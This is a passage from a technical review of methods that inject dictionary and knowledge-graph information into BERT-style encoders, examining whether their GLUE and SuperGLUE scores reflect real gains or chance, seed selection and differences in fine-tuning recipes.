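# Does Adding External Knowledge to Pretrained Language Models Improve General Language-Understanding Benchmarks?

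## Language models, sources of knowledge and the GLUE tests

Knowledge injection means giving a pretrained language model information from an outside source, such as a dictionary or a database of facts. Such a model is a neural network that first learns to predict words in large collections of text, and that developers then adapt to particular tasks. Since 2019 researchers have injected dictionary definitions, descriptions of people and places, and numerical summaries of databases into BERT, which Google released in 2018, and into its successors. The enriched models often do better on tests about named people, places and facts. Their scores usually change little on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English tests that a reader should mostly be able to answer from the given text. Several of these tests have so few questions that chance alone can produce a small change.

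### Encoders

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns each token in a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens, to its left and right, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The smaller standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million adjustable parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

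Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on two tasks. In the first, the model predicted the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15% of positions from all the surrounding text. A blank replaced the token at 80% of those positions, a random token replaced it at 10%, and the original stayed in place at the remaining 10%. They mixed the inputs because blanks never occur in later use, so a network trained only on blanks would face a mismatch. In the second task, the model predicted whether one passage really followed another. The training text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). Because the text included Wikipedia, it already contained much of what a database could add about well-known people and places.

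To turn a pretrained model into a sentiment classifier, for example, a developer adds one layer on top and continues training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. BERT's input always begins with a special marker, and the marker's final vector, C, represents the whole text. The new layer is a table of weights, W, with one row per label. It computes softmax(CWᵀ), which converts one raw score per label into probabilities. For a task with two labels, BERT-base needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights, though fine-tuning also adjusts the 110 million pretrained ones. If the task concerns two sentences, both go into the same input with a separator between them. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor that many knowledge-injection studies start from, keeps BERT's design and trains it longer, on more data and in larger batches.

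### Where the outside knowledge comes from

Some sources describe words, such as Wiktionary, a free dictionary written by volunteers, and WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and connects the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Others describe the world. Wikidata, the companion database of Wikipedia, holds facts about people, places, works and organisations, and ConceptNet collects everyday associations, for example that people use a knife for cutting.

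Wikidata and ConceptNet are knowledge graphs, which store each fact as a triple (h, r, t) of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To use these facts with a sentence, a program must first find which entries the sentence mentions, a step called entity linking. The program finds a name such as "Washington" and then chooses among the entries it could refer to, which may include a president, a city or a state. If it chooses wrongly, the model receives facts about the wrong entity.

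A neural network cannot take in a graph directly, so many projects first convert it into entity embeddings, one vector per entity. The usual method is TransE, which treats a relation like a movement through space (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Knowledge Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models*). It gives every entity and relation a vector, and training adjusts these so that, for each true triple, the head entity's vector plus the relation's vector approximately equals the tail entity's vector (h + r ≈ t).

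A two-dimensional example shows how vectors can represent entities and relations. Paris is at (1, 1), Berlin at (4, 1), France at (1, 3) and Germany at (4, 3), and "capital of" is the vector (0, 2). Adding "capital of" to Paris gives the position of France, and adding it to Berlin gives the position of Germany. For the false triple (Paris, capital of, Germany), the sum is a distance of 3 from Germany. Training reduces this distance for true triples and increases it for false ones, which are made by swapping in a wrong entity.

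Because h + r is a single point, the method has to place all the songs that Bob Dylan composed near that point, however different they are. Later methods such as TransH and TransR let an entity take different positions under different relations. With all of these methods, the model receives an entity's position relative to other entities, but no text.

### How the knowledge enters the model

The simplest way to give a language model external knowledge is to add text to its input. For example, a system can look up a rare word in Wiktionary and append the definition to the sentence for the encoder to process together. This needs no change to the network, but the definition takes up input length, and the encoder has to identify which parts of it are relevant.

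Another way is to add vectors inside the model. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, did so with a model best called Tsinghua ERNIE, since the company Baidu has an unrelated family of models under the same name. They ran TransE on a part of Wikidata with 5.0 million entities and 24.3 million triples, which gave each entity a vector of 100 numbers. The lower six layers of their network process the text as BERT does. In the upper six, a token w that begins a linked name is combined with its entity vector e:

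h = σ(W₁w + W₂e + b)

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The layer then computes a new token vector and a new entity vector from h. The term W₂e drops out for a token with no linked entity. A sentence without recognised names therefore gets no information directly from the graph, although the extra pretraining may still have changed the network's weights.

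Tsinghua ERNIE also adds knowledge through an extra training objective. During pretraining on Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues hid 15% of the links between tokens and entities, and the model had to pick the right entity for each token from those in the passage. In another 5% of cases they substituted a random entity, to make the model tolerant of linking errors. After they discarded every sentence with fewer than three entities, their corpus had about 4.5 billion tokens and 140 million linked entities, or roughly one entity per 32 tokens. Ordinary prose usually contains fewer names.

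The remaining common route is the adapter, a small extra module between the layers of a finished model. *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models* (Fichtl, Vladika and Groh, 2024) describes the usual design, in which the module reduces a vector of d numbers to m, applies a non-linear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original input. Each adapter adds 2md + d + m parameters, about 99,000 for d = 768 and m = 64. The developer freezes the original network and trains only the adapters on the new knowledge, so the model should not lose what it had already learned. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Whitehouse, 2024) adds two further routes, an external memory and retrieval of relevant documents when the model is in use.

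### The nine GLUE tasks

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) from nine existing English datasets, each about single sentences or pairs of sentences. Four of the tasks concern inference, which means deciding whether a second text follows from a first. The CoLA, MNLI and RTE examples below are real items that *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reproduces. The others are invented in the style of their task.

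| Task | What the model decides | Example | Training items | Test items | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | "John made Bill master of himself." Yes | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat." Negative | 67,000 | 1,800 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | "The firm cut 200 jobs." / "The firm laid off 200 people." Yes | 3,700 | 1,700 | accuracy and F1 |
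| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | "A man plays a guitar." / "A man plays a flute." Middling | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora the same? | "How do I learn to swim?" / "What is the best way to learn swimming?" Yes | 364,000 | 391,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does the second text follow, conflict, or neither? | A man from St. Louis recalls a mostly losing team. / "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." Conflict | 393,000 | 20,000 | accuracy |
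| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | "When did the bridge open?" / "The bridge, which opened in 1932, has eight lanes." Yes | 105,000 | 5,400 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | Some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians. / "Slovenia has 3,000 inhabitants." No | 2,500 | 3,000 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow after a noun replaces its pronoun? | "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall." / "The cupboard was too tall." No | 634 | 146 | accuracy |

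Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. CoLA scores look much lower than the rest because they use the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Tables usually multiply it by 100.

The Slovenia item is fairly typical of these tasks because outside facts can help but are not required. Someone who knows the country's population can reject the claim at once, but a careful reader who has never heard of Slovenia can still see that the text counts only the Italians there and does not support the claim. Wang and colleagues also wrote a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 inference items, some of which call for world knowledge, but it does not count towards the GLUE score.

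That score is a plain average over tasks, so RTE, with 3,000 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. WNLI, with 146, would count equally. Some sentences in its development set also appear in the training set with the opposite answer, so a model that memorises its training data does worse than chance there. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their average, and most later papers do the same, which leaves eight tasks.

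### SuperGLUE

BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE's public leaderboard in 2018. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*.

| Task | What the model decides | Training / development / test items |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer, yes or no, to a search-engine question, given a Wikipedia passage | 9,427 / 3,270 / 3,245 |
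| CB | Whether a writer is committed to the truth of an embedded clause | 250 / 57 / 250 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect | 400 / 100 / 500 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a paragraph are true | 5,100 / 953 / 1,800 |
| ReCoRD | Which name from a news article fills a gap | 101,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 |
| RTE | As in GLUE | 2,500 / 278 / 300 |
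| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 6,000 / 638 / 1,400 |
| WSC | Whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun | 554 / 104 / 146 |

The 300 test items for RTE look like a misprint for 3,000, because the paper's text describes the data as identical to GLUE's.

People averaged an estimated 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and BERT-large scored 69.0. The selection rules excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as understanding medical notes, though WSC items do rely on common sense, which the paper calls "everyday knowledge". Studies of knowledge injection need particular care with WiC because its sentences come from WordNet, VerbNet (a database of verbs) and Wiktionary. A model enriched from WordNet or Wiktionary may have been exposed to the entries the answers are based on. For this reason, the SuperGLUE rules forbid systems from using the sense-labelled source sentences.

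### Where the two benchmarks stand

Researchers who still report GLUE are mostly developers of new encoders. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports a GLUE average of 89.0, citing the benchmark's "widespread adoption" as the reason for using it while acknowledging that researchers have long known its limits. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 for an English encoder with 31 million parameters, which is higher than BERT-base scores with over three times as many. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) compares published encoders of up to 500 million parameters, and its own model has the highest average, 91.0. These figures all come from development sets, so they are only roughly comparable with the human estimate of 87.1, which was made on test items.

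Top GLUE scores now rise slowly. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, scores 88.9 in Park and colleagues' table, so seven years of work on encoders of that size have added 2.1 points. RoBERTa-large and the newer model both score 96.4 on SST-2. Nearly half of the 2.1-point gain comes from RTE, where accuracy rose from 86.6 to 93.9, or about twenty more correct answers on a development set of 277 items. Adding parameters also helps little. Shtopko and colleagues cite the Ettin encoders, where going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters added 0.8 points. Park and colleagues found that GLUE scores stop rising after one to two trillion tokens of pretraining.

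SuperGLUE scores are just as close to the ceiling. Microsoft's encoder DeBERTa passed the human estimate in January 2021. The recent encoder papers have largely stopped using SuperGLUE. ModernELECTRA has no SuperGLUE score, and UltraBERT uses only its BoolQ task, as one of six question sets in a side experiment.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, in which the best models have reached a ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. GLUE is close to saturation, so if a model with Wikidata scores the same as one without, the facts may be useless for these tasks, or the tests may have too little room left to show a benefit. The second explanation is weaker for studies from 2019 and 2020 that started from BERT-base, which had several points to gain.

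High scores are also an uncertain sign of understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how GLUE, a selection of existing datasets, came to be used as a general measure of progress in the field. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites studies in which models with near-perfect scores made errors when test items were paraphrased or otherwise slightly changed.

### How far a score moves by chance

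Suppose a model would answer a share p of all possible items correctly, and a test contains n of them. The measured accuracy then scatters around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

RTE's public development set has 277 items, so one answer changes accuracy by 0.36 points. At 75% accuracy the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/277), or about 2.6 points, so two standard errors on each side gives a range of roughly 70% to 80%. On the test set of about 3,000 items, the standard error at the same accuracy is 0.8 points. The CB development set in SuperGLUE has 57 items, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.8 points.

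Two models tested on the same items share much of this scatter, since both find the same items easy, so the comparison depends on the items where they disagree. If an enriched model gains 15 RTE answers that plain BERT had wrong and loses 10 that BERT had right, it finishes five answers ahead, a rise of 1.8 points. If the added knowledge had no effect, a lead at least that large would still occur about one time in five, the same as the chance of 15 or more heads in 25 coin tosses, although the rise would look like a success in a results table. The same rise adds 0.2 points to an average over eight tasks.

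Fine-tuning also adds random variation. The new classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples are random and depend on a number called the seed, so runs of the same recipe with different seeds give different models. Devlin and colleagues found BERT-large unstable on the small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the run with the best development score. This is a legitimate way to choose a model for the test set, but the best run's development score overstates how well the recipe typically does, and more runs make the overstatement larger. Shtopko and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings per task with one seed and report the best. If 40 runs differed only by chance, the best would on average score about two standard deviations above the typical run.

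Park and colleagues are more careful with CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE, which they call unstable. They run four seeds and report the median, which does not rise just because seeds are added. Each of the four results is the best of a search over settings, so the scores are still somewhat inflated. When they re-ran Ettin under their own procedure, the GLUE average was within 0.2 points of the published one, but RTE for the larger model was 91.7 instead of 92.8, a difference of three answers.

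A single task can also move the average for reasons that have little to do with a model's general quality. Park and colleagues briefly continued pretraining a finished encoder with a different objective, detecting tokens that another network had replaced. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while the average of the other tasks rose by half a point. Judging whether a word fits its context is close to judging whether a sentence is acceptable, which is what CoLA tests. Any extra pretraining, including the kind that injects knowledge, could shift one task like this, so a gain in the average should be read alongside the scores for each task.

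Papers mostly give development scores because the answers to the test sets are not public. To get a test score, researchers must upload their predictions to the GLUE website, which accepts two submissions a day. Some papers, such as *EmbBERT* (2025), which presents a model for devices with very little memory, treat the development set as the test set. Development and test scores are not comparable. BERT-base averages 79.6 in the test results of Devlin and colleagues and 84.7 in the development results that Park and colleagues list. Half of that gap comes from QQP, where the older figure is an F1 score of 71.2 and the newer one is an accuracy of 91.4. *NeoBERT* nevertheless places BERT's test scores in a table of development scores. If an enriched model's development scores were compared with BERT's test scores, the model would appear to gain about five points even if the added knowledge had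 no effect.

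## Models built on knowledge graphs that use GLUE as a check for harm

Training a pretrained model on facts changes the same weights that hold what it has learned about language and can overwrite some of it, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Between 2019 and 2021, four teams added facts from Wikidata or ConceptNet to BERT or RoBERTa to improve results on tests about entities or common sense. Their models did better on those tests. The teams ran GLUE mainly to check whether the models had become worse at other language tasks, and all four reported scores close to those of the original model.

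### Tsinghua ERNIE

After six ordinary text layers, each of Tsinghua ERNIE's six upper layers works on two sequences, the token vectors and the shorter vectors of the linked entities. The tokens first exchange information through self-attention, the step in which a network updates each vector with a weighted mix of the others. The entities do the same among themselves. The layer then fuses the first token of each linked name with its entity, h = σ(W₁w + W₂e + b), and computes from h a new token vector w′ and a new entity vector e′ for the next layer:

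w′ = σ(W₃h + b₃)

e′ = σ(W₄h + b₄)

In a sentence about Bob Dylan writing "Blowin' in the Wind", the model receives Dylan's Wikidata vector at the token "Bob". From the next layer on, self-attention can pass information from it to any other token, including the start-of-input marker, whose final vector the GLUE classifier uses.

These equations alone do not force the network to use the entity vectors, since training could simply push W₂ towards zero. The objective of restoring hidden links gives it a reason to use them. For a token whose link is missing, the network computes a probability for each entity in the passage:

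p(eⱼ | w) = exp(Lw · eⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Lw · eₖ)

L is a learned matrix that shrinks the token vector to 100 numbers, the length of an entity vector, and the dot is a dot product, which turns two vectors into one score. The sum covers only the entities in the passage, because summing over all five million would take too much computation. This also makes the task easier, since a random guess in a passage with three entities is right one time in three.

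Zhang and colleagues added this objective to BERT's two. They started from BERT's released weights, kept the TransE vectors fixed and trained for a single pass through their Wikipedia corpus. The model has 114 million parameters, 4 million more than BERT-base. They submitted its predictions to the GLUE website and compared the test scores with BERT's from the leaderboard. MNLI has two scores because half of its test items come from the same genres as the training data and half from other genres.

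| Model | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.6 / 83.4 | 71.2 | – | 93.5 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE | 84.0 / 83.2 | 71.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 52.3 | 83.2 | 88.2 | 68.8 |

Tsinghua ERNIE is 0.2 points behind on average across the eight figures that both rows have. The largest differences are a loss of 2.6 points on STS-B and a gain of 2.4 on RTE, or about 72 of its 3,000 test items. Both tasks have small training sets, where Zhang and colleagues call the results unstable, and with only one submission per model, it is impossible to tell how much a different seed would have changed the scores.

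Zhang and colleagues concluded from the tie that "GLUE does not require external knowledge for language representation" and that the model had not lost any textual information. Each conclusion relies on the other being true. The score would also stay the same if the facts helped a little and the extra training hurt about as much, and a single comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The table rules out a large loss. On the tasks with plentiful training data, the scores differ by at most 0.6 points, and a drop of several points on MNLI's 20,000 test items would have been obvious. The table is much weaker evidence that the facts were useless. If 5% of a task's items need an outside fact, and the graph raises accuracy on those items from 60% to 80%, the task score rises by one point. STS-B and RTE each moved by more than that here, in opposite directions.

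The GLUE comparison between Tsinghua ERNIE and BERT doesn't separate the effect of the knowledge graph from the effect of more text, because ERNIE had an extra pass through Wikipedia and BERT did not. Zhang and colleagues tested versions of ERNIE without the entity vectors and without the link objective, but only on a dataset of relations between entities.

### KEPLER

Wang, Gao and colleagues included such a control in *KEPLER*. Their model also omits the entity linker and the fusion layers, which slow a model down in use and can give it the wrong entity. Tsinghua ERNIE looks up a stored vector for Paris, whereas KEPLER runs the opening section of the Wikipedia article on Paris through its language model, RoBERTa-base, and uses the final vector of the marker at the start of that text as the vector for Paris.

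The graph objective takes a true triple and a false one with a random head or tail. It measures for each the TransE distance ‖h + r − t‖, here the sum of the absolute differences between h + r and t. With d for the true triple's distance and d′ for the false one's, the loss is

−log s(γ − d) − log s(d′ − γ)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is a margin, set to 4. A true triple at distance 1 costs −log s(3), about 0.05, and one at distance 7 costs about 3.05. For a false triple the costs are the other way round. The relation vector r comes from a small table that the model learns alongside, but h and t come from the encoder, so training on this loss also changes how the network processes descriptions.

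Wang, Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa on this loss together with its usual loss for predicting hidden words. The facts came from Wikidata5M, a graph they built with 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million triples. The hidden-word training used 13 GB of text from Wikipedia and books. Keeping the hidden-word loss mattered, since a version trained on the graph loss alone scored 62.0 on a test of relations between entities, compared with 70.2 for a model never trained on the graph loss. They chose γ and the length of training by results on that relation test and on predicting missing links in the graph, so their GLUE scores did not benefit from this selection.

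The finished KEPLER is an ordinary RoBERTa with different weights, and it retrieves no outside information when answering a question. Training on 13 GB of additional text could change GLUE scores even without a graph, so Wang, Gao and colleagues also trained "Our RoBERTa" from the same starting weights on the same text, using only the hidden-word objective. Their table gives development scores, each the median of five runs. The last column, added here, is the mean of the row's nine scores.

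| Model | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA | STS-B | MRPC | RTE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.5 / 87.2 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 63.6 | 91.2 | 90.2 | 80.9 | 86.7 |
| Our RoBERTa (control) | 87.1 / 86.8 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 94.7 | 63.4 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 82.3 | 86.4 |
| KEPLER | 87.2 / 86.5 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 63.6 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 | 86.8 |
| KEPLER, descriptions only | 85.9 / 85.6 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 55.8 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 78.3 | 84.7 |

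KEPLER is within 0.3 points of the control on MNLI, QNLI, SST-2, CoLA and STS-B. It leads by 0.8 on QQP, 0.9 on MRPC and 2.9 on RTE. The RTE lead is eight answers out of 277 and accounts for two thirds of KEPLER's advantage in the mean. The MRPC lead is about four pairs out of the 408 that *Matrix-Transformation Based Low-Rank Adaptation (MTLoRA)* (2024) counts in the development set. Of these three tasks, only QQP has plentiful data. So the graph objective did no visible harm, and any benefit was very small.

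The last row is the clearest case of harm. This version kept the graph objective but took the hidden words only from the entity descriptions instead of Wikipedia and books. CoLA fell to 55.8, against 63.4 for the control, and MNLI and RTE also fell. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions being few (2.3 GB) and similar to one another. The openings of encyclopedia articles mostly state what something is, so a model that trains only on them sees a narrow range of sentence patterns. This matters for CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is acceptable English. The facts were the same as in the main version, so comparing only this row with RoBERTa could have led readers to blame the knowledge for a loss that came from the choice of text.

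### CoLAKE

A single stored vector has to summarise everything the graph holds about an entity, but different facts are relevant in different sentences. For a sentence about Harry Potter's duel with Voldemort, the useful triple is (Harry Potter, enemy of, Lord Voldemort), and for one about his parents it is (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter). *CoLAKE* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2020) therefore gave the network a piece of the graph itself during pretraining.

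Their program links the names in a sentence, replaces each with a node for its entity, and adds up to 15 of that entity's triples from Wikidata5M, chosen at random. Relations such as "mother" become nodes as well. The sentence's own tokens all connect to one another, while the added nodes connect only along the graph. The network enforces this inside self-attention:

new vectors = softmax(A + M)V

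A holds a score for every pair of nodes, V holds the content each node passes on, and M is 0 for connected pairs and −∞ for the rest. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so information travels one link per layer.

The training objective extends BERT's masked-word prediction to the whole graph. The model learns to predict a masked 15% of all nodes, which can be words, entities or relations. For a masked entity, it chooses between the correct one and 200 random others, because scoring all three million would be too slow. Masked names were too easy to predict because the model could often identify an entity such as Harry Potter from the surrounding triples without using the sentence, so Sun and colleagues removed the triples in half of the cases. They started from RoBERTa-base and trained on 26 million graphs.

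| Task | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.5 / 87.3 | 87.2 / 86.5 | 87.4 / 87.2 |
| QQP | 91.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CoLA | 63.6 | 62.3 | 63.4 |
| STS-B | 91.2 | 89.4 | 90.8 |
| MRPC | 90.2 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 78.7 | 70.8 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 86.4 | 84.9 | 86.3 |

CoLAKE averages 86.3 on the GLUE development sets, 0.1 points below RoBERTa, and its score on each task is within 0.8 points of RoBERTa's. Sun and colleagues describe how they linked entities for their tests of entity types and relations, but not for GLUE. The GLUE inputs were therefore probably plain sentences with no triples for the model to use. If so, the scores measure only the effect of graph training on the model's weights.

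Zhang and colleagues concluded from Tsinghua ERNIE's tie on GLUE that solving the benchmark generally takes no factual knowledge. Wang, Gao and colleagues cite them for this view, and Sun and colleagues begin their GLUE experiment by assuming it. A tie in either paper is consistent with the view, but neither experiment tested it.

### BERT_CS

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Align, Mask and Select*, turned everyday facts from ConceptNet into multiple-choice questions. For the triple (population, at location, city), their program finds a Wikipedia sentence containing both "population" and "city", here one about Birmingham being the largest city by population. It blanks out "city" and offers five answers: city, Michigan, Petrie dish, country, and "area with people inhabiting". The wrong answers come from other ConceptNet triples with "population" and the same relation, so they are also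 places where a population might be found.

The method produced 16.3 million questions from about 607,000 triples. The model, BERT_CS, processes the question once with each of the five candidates, computes a score from the marker's vector each time, and learns to score the right candidate highest. Ye and colleagues dropped BERT's own objectives during this stage. Adding the hidden-word objective back lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 60.8 to 59.9, but they did not report its effect on GLUE.

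They also trained a version on the bare triples, with the first concept and the relation as the question and no sentence around them. The GLUE test scores were as follows, again with the mean of the nine figures added:

| Task | BERT-base | BERT-base, bare triples | BERT_CS-base | BERT-large | BERT_CS-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 / 83.4 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 84.7 / 83.9 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 86.7 / 85.8 |
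| QQP | 71.2 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| CoLA | 52.1 | 49.6 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| STS-B | 85.8 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| MRPC | 88.9 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Mean | 79.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 82.0 |

The smaller BERT_CS gains 3.1 points on RTE and 2.2 on CoLA and loses 3.0 on MRPC. Almost all of these differences disappear in the larger model. The comparison also slightly favors BERT_CS, because Ye and colleagues trained it with five seeds and kept the run with the best development score, whereas their BERT-base scores match the leaderboard scores in Tsinghua ERNIE's table on every task the two tables share. They do not attribute the small gain to the facts, and hypothesize that commonsense knowledge "may not be required for the GLUE tasks".

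The bare-triple version is worse than plain BERT on all nine figures. It used the same triples as BERT_CS, so the facts cannot explain the lower scores. Ye and colleagues think that training on sentence fragments made the model worse at handling full sentences. This fits the fall in KEPLER's scores when its hidden words came only from descriptions. The bare-triple version also had far fewer questions, 1.2 million.

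The result differs on WNLI, the pronoun task that most papers leave out of the GLUE average. Ye and colleagues rewrote its items as multiple-choice questions about what the pronoun refers to and trained both large models on a separate set of 1,322 pronoun examples. BERT_CS-large scored 83.6 on the test set and BERT-large 78.5. The lead amounts to only about seven of the 146 test items, but it weakens the general claim, since WNLI depends on common sense more plainly than any other GLUE task.

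### Why KEPLER has two scores on RTE

Sun and colleagues list KEPLER at 70.8 on RTE, but KEPLER's own paper gives 85.2. Both are development scores on the same 277 items, so they differ by about 40 answers. Sun and colleagues cannot have measured their figure, because they mention that the KEPLER team had not yet released the model. It almost certainly comes from an earlier draft by Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), which matches their KEPLER figures on MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2, whereas the published version differs slightly on QQP and SST-2.

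Between the two versions, Wang, Gao and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned for the small tasks. In the published paper, they trained each model on MNLI before training it on STS-B, MRPC or RTE. MNLI is nearly the same task as RTE and has over 150 times as many training examples, so a model trained on MNLI has already learned what the task is before it trains on RTE.

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, measured how much this can matter. They fine-tuned BERT-large on one large labelled dataset and then on each GLUE task, with 20 restarts per small task, and kept the best run. These were RTE's development scores:

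| Training before RTE | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0 |
| MNLI | 83.4 |
| SNLI, inference about image captions | 80.1 |
| QQP | 74.7 |
| Telling real sentences from scrambled ones | 59.6 |

On the test set, the RTE score rose from 70.1 to 80.1, or about 300 more correct answers out of 3,000. This gain, made without a knowledge graph, is larger than any that the four knowledge models showed on a GLUE task. But the extra step lowered CoLA's development score from 62.1 to 59.8 with MNLI, and to 52.4 with the scrambled sentences.

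The effect of the MNLI step varies by model. *MPNet* (2020) reports that its encoder scores 81.0 on the RTE test set with the step and 79.8 without it. Between the KEPLER draft and the published table, plain RoBERTa rose from 78.7 to 80.9 and the control from 78.0 to 82.3. If the step adds two to four points for models so similar to KEPLER, it probably does not explain all of KEPLER's 14.4-point rise. Wang, Gao and colleagues had also raised the margin γ from 2 to 4, and in the draft they described KEPLER's results on small datasets like RTE as unstable.

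KEPLER may also have needed the MNLI step more than the others did. Its graph objective trains the vector of the opening marker to serve as an entity's position, and the GLUE classifier uses the same vector. RTE's 2,500 examples may be too few to retrain it to summarize a sentence pair, while MNLI's 393,000 may be enough. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not compare the final KEPLER with and without MNLI, which would settle this.

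The change of recipe reversed the result of the harm check on RTE. KEPLER is 7.2 points behind its control in the draft, which looks like damage from the graph, but 2.9 points ahead in the published paper. The change also reversed the ranking of KEPLER and CoLAKE. With the draft scores, CoLAKE's average is 1.4 points higher than KEPLER's, and more than half of that lead comes from RTE. With the published scores, KEPLER's average is 86.8, above CoLAKE's 86.3.

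The same mismatch occurs outside research on knowledge. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports development scores from models trained only on each task's own data, and uses the MNLI step only for its test leaderboard entry. *MPNet* compares its own RTE development score of 85.8, obtained with the MNLI step, with RoBERTa's 78.7, obtained without it. KEPLER's published table may also mix the two recipes, since its RoBERTa scores on STS-B and MRPC, 91.2 and 90.2, are identical to those in the draft. The control is therefore a safer comparison than the RoBERTa row.

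Researchers still train models on MNLI before fine-tuning them on other tasks. *Get more for less* (2024) starts RTE and MRPC from a BERT already trained on MNLI, and *MoLEx* (2025) fine-tunes RoBERTa both from its plain pretrained weights and from a version trained on MNLI. Readers therefore need to know the starting weights of both a knowledge-enriched model and its baseline to interpret the model's RTE score.

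## Models that report gains on GLUE or SuperGLUE

Some teams report that adding external knowledge raised a model's GLUE or SuperGLUE score, by up to 3.3 points. These models usually differ from their baselines in other ways too. Many trained for longer, on more text, or with more parameters, and some teams fine-tuned them differently or scored them on different items. KEPLER's team controlled for the extra text by training plain RoBERTa on it, but most of the teams below ran no such control.

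### DictBERT

The largest reported gain comes from dictionary definitions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DictBERT*, trained BERT-large further on the Cambridge Dictionary, which has 315,000 entries. For the entry "forest", the network reads the word followed by its definition, with the word itself hidden, and has to predict "forest" from the definition. The network also learns to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It computes one vector for "forest" with its definition (h), one for "woodland" (hₛ) and one for "desert" (hₐ), and the loss is

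−log( exp(h·hₛ) / (exp(h·hₛ) + exp(h·hₐ)) )

The loss is about 0.13 when the dot product is 2 for the synonym and 0 for the antonym, and about 2.13 when the two values are swapped.

Chen and colleagues then froze DictBERT and ran it beside an ordinary BERT-large, which they fine-tuned on each GLUE task. A program finds the dictionary words in the input, and DictBERT turns each word and its definition into a vector, with a separate vector for each sense. BERT-large compares its start-marker vector with these entry vectors and computes a weighted sum of them, giving more relevant entries more weight. The classifier uses both the start-marker vector and this sum. The best version makes this comparison at every layer.

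The table shows that version. The last column gives the gain when Chen and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa-large instead.

| Task | BERT-large | DictBERT | Gain | Gain over RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 64.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| QQP | 89.3 | 90.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| STS-B | 87.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| MRPC | 89.3 | 92.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
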